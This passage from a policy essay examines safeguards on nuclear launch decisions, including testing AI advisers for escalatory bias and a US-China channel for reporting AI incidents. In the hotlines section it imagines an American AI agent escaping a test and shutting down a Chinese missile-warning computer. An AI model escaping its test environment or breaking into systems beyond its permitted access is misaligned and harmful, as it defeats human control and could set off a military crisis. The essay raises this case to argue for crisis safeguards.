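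A two-sensor rule causes delay because radars detect missiles later than satellites do. If a nearby submarine fired the missile, a strict version of the rule could leave the president almost no time to launch before the warheads land. The rule could also fail if an attacker first disabled the radars. Planners could treat the loss of a radar as a warning sign, but radars also fail for reasons unrelated to an attack.

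### Showing doubt and testing advisers

A warning screen could show how uncertain an assessment is and which analysts or sensors disagree with it. Instead of "attack likely, 70 per cent", a president might see "between 20 and 80 per cent; radar operators disagree". American intelligence agencies already record dissent in some of their written estimates. Showing disagreement makes it harder for staff to hide a weak case behind a single number, but a leader can still pick whichever end of the range supports their preference for striking or waiting.

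The European workshop described earlier tried a more active approach. Pogrebna and Paul report that each group played the same crisis three times: once with ordinary information, once with deepfakes and cyber disruption added, and once with software that also flagged where a bias might enter the decision. The flags appeared before the group discussed its choice and did not recommend anything. This resembles the kind of AI check that seems best suited to fear and pride. But every group saw the flags last, in a crisis it had already played twice, so practice could explain any improvement. Some participants also complained about the simulation's AI in general, saying "we didn't know what it was optimising for".

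Governments could also test AI advisers for escalatory bias before using them. Simulations have shown that a deadline or a change in wording can alter a language model's recommendations. A tester could therefore give the adviser the same evidence in a calm briefing and in an angry one that describes allies watching for weakness. If the angry briefing produces more recommendations to strike, the adviser is amplifying the leader's emotion.

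Such a test needs real attacks as well as false alarms, so that an adviser can't pass by always recommending patience. Testers would have to report how often the adviser urged force unnecessarily and how often it missed a real attack. Even if it made no dangerous recommendations in 200 simulated crises, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, and a test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Passing could also make leaders trust the adviser too much, as the student nuclear experiment suggests they might after a run of good advice.

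Testing can show whether the software makes fear or pride worse, but it doesn't help when a leader is already furious before the briefing. Other proposals therefore change the human side of the decision.

### A second person's consent

American launch crews work under a rule that no one person can launch a missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later said that in 1974 he was worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind and told commanders to check with the defense secretary before carrying out unusual orders. Schlesinger had no clear legal power to block such an order, so the safeguard depended on officers choosing to call him.

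Reformers have proposed formal limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. A bill that Democratic members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2016 would bar a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that an order to strike first is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Both plans would still let the president order a response to a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval.

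This proposal answers the fear-and-pride argument most directly, because one person's rage would no longer be enough to start a nuclear war. How well it works depends on who the second person is. A defence secretary who owes the job to the president and has just heard the same frightening briefing may agree. Kertzer's experiments give little reason to think that adding people makes a group calmer. A better check would be someone who has separate access to the warning data and whom the president could not dismiss during the crisis.

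Exempting retaliation from the rule protects deterrence but leaves a serious gap, because a president who mistook a false alarm for an attack could launch alone. If the rule did cover retaliation, an enemy might try to kill the second person or cut communications, and a country under real attack could lose minutes looking for a deputy. As with conventional strikes, the second person should be able to stop a launch but not order one.

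### More time and lower alert

The president has around ten minutes to decide because the United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. It has about 400 of these missiles in fixed silos, whose locations Russia and China know. It also has submarines at sea, which an enemy would find very hard to destroy at the same time. A president could therefore decide in advance to retaliate only after an attack had landed, rather than launch on warning alone.

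Waiting makes good judgement much easier. When satellites report long-range missiles from Russia, nobody can be certain within ten minutes that the report is true, but after about half an hour everybody will know. A president who waits doesn't have to estimate probabilities while frightened, and a false alarm passes without a launch. Waiting also removes the fear that the president's own missiles will be lost unless they are used at once. It doesn't remove anger, which could be stronger once a real attack has killed people.

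The risk is that a real attack destroys most of the silos, kills the president or breaks the links to the submarines. An enemy who expected this might see an advantage in striking first. Supporters therefore have to show that enough submarines and communications would survive.

Lowering alert levels creates a physical delay, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles so that crews need hours or days to prepare a launch. In 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers and some missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with reductions of his own. A slow launch gives a leader's first reaction time to fade, as happened over the days of the Cuban missile crisis. But in a crisis one side might start putting warheads back, and the other might take this as preparation for an attack and hurry to do the same. Pride could make this worse, because neither leader would want to stand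 down first.

### Training leaders to recognise bias

In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott recommend education and training along with better procedures. In their study about a fictional war with Iran, highly punitive people who said they had compared how many people the two bombs would kill were 25 times as likely to choose the less deadly nuclear strike as people without those traits. This suggests that training could teach a leader to notice when a terrible option looks acceptable only because the alternative is worse. Training is less likely to change a lifelong belief in harsh punishment.

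Rehearsal may also cause the overconfidence it is meant to correct. Participants in the European workshop reassured themselves with thoughts such as "we've modelled this before", which Pogrebna and Paul treat as part of an illusion of control. A useful exercise would therefore sometimes let a careful plan fail because of an accident, or withhold information the leader expects. Training adds no delay during a real attack, but leaders have to agree to attend, and the proudest leaders may be the least willing.

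Post, Slovic and McDermott accept that no decision procedure can replace measures that make crises rarer, including arms control and communication between rivals.

### Hotlines and AI incidents

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. Even a direct line helps only if its messages reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alert reached Boris Yeltsin. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

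AI creates new kinds of incidents that a government might need to explain quickly. For example, an American AI agent might escape a test and shut down a computer at a Chinese missile-warning centre. Officers there might think the United States was blinding them before an attack. The United States could quickly tell them that the agent was American, that nobody had ordered the intrusion and that engineers had stopped it. This could calm the officers if they believed it.

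The United States and China first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023 and began diplomatic talks in Switzerland in 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Sullivan said Beijing tends to see American proposals for limits on a technology as "a trap". Interest revived in spring 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

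At their September summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. They also set up a regular dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement did not include a starting date for the channel, a definition of an incident or a list of what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

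In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said two steps were still missing. Each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

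Progress since the summit has been slow. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had established the dialogue and expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the alert channel was still under development on 12 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a threshold for reporting.

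A working channel would reduce fear by letting a government give a rival an innocent explanation before the rival settles on a hostile one. Pride could stop a government from using the channel, since it would have to admit that it or one of its companies had lost control of its software. Rules that make notification automatic would help, because officials could then report an embarrassing incident without deciding to apologise. Leaders may also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A government could also lie by blaming a deliberate cyberattack on a runaway AI, so the receiving side would need technical details it could check for itself.

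### Whether rivals can verify the promises

Satellites cannot detect whether AI helped write a president's briefing. Inspectors would have to see the software, data and procedures inside a rival's nuclear command system, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Even if a state let them in, it could install a different model after they left. The UN resolution only urges nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and to share information about them voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security".

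A promise that a human will make the final decision may need little verification. A leader who lets faulty software start a nuclear war is likely to die in it, so each side has its own reason to keep the promise. The promise is also easier to believe if Singer is right that leaders never wanted to give up this power. Self-interest is less reassuring when AI is used for warning or planning, because a government may think that faster software makes it safer and that its rival is already using it.

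Outsiders can partly check some of the other measures. Satellites can show whether bombers are on alert or submarines have left port, but not whether a president has decided to wait before retaliating. Several countries have satellites that can detect missile launches, so a state that fails to announce a test is likely to get caught. Reports of AI incidents would be harder to check, because a state could keep quiet about an accident that caused no damage abroad.

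Domestic overseers can examine American systems more closely than a rival's inspectors could. Congress could require the Pentagon to report each year, in secret if necessary, on where AI contributes to warning, intelligence summaries and option lists, and have cleared investigators compare the report with the actual systems. Legislators could then check whether their own government was keeping its word, which Section 1638 currently gives them no way to do, although this would not directly reassure Beijing or Moscow.
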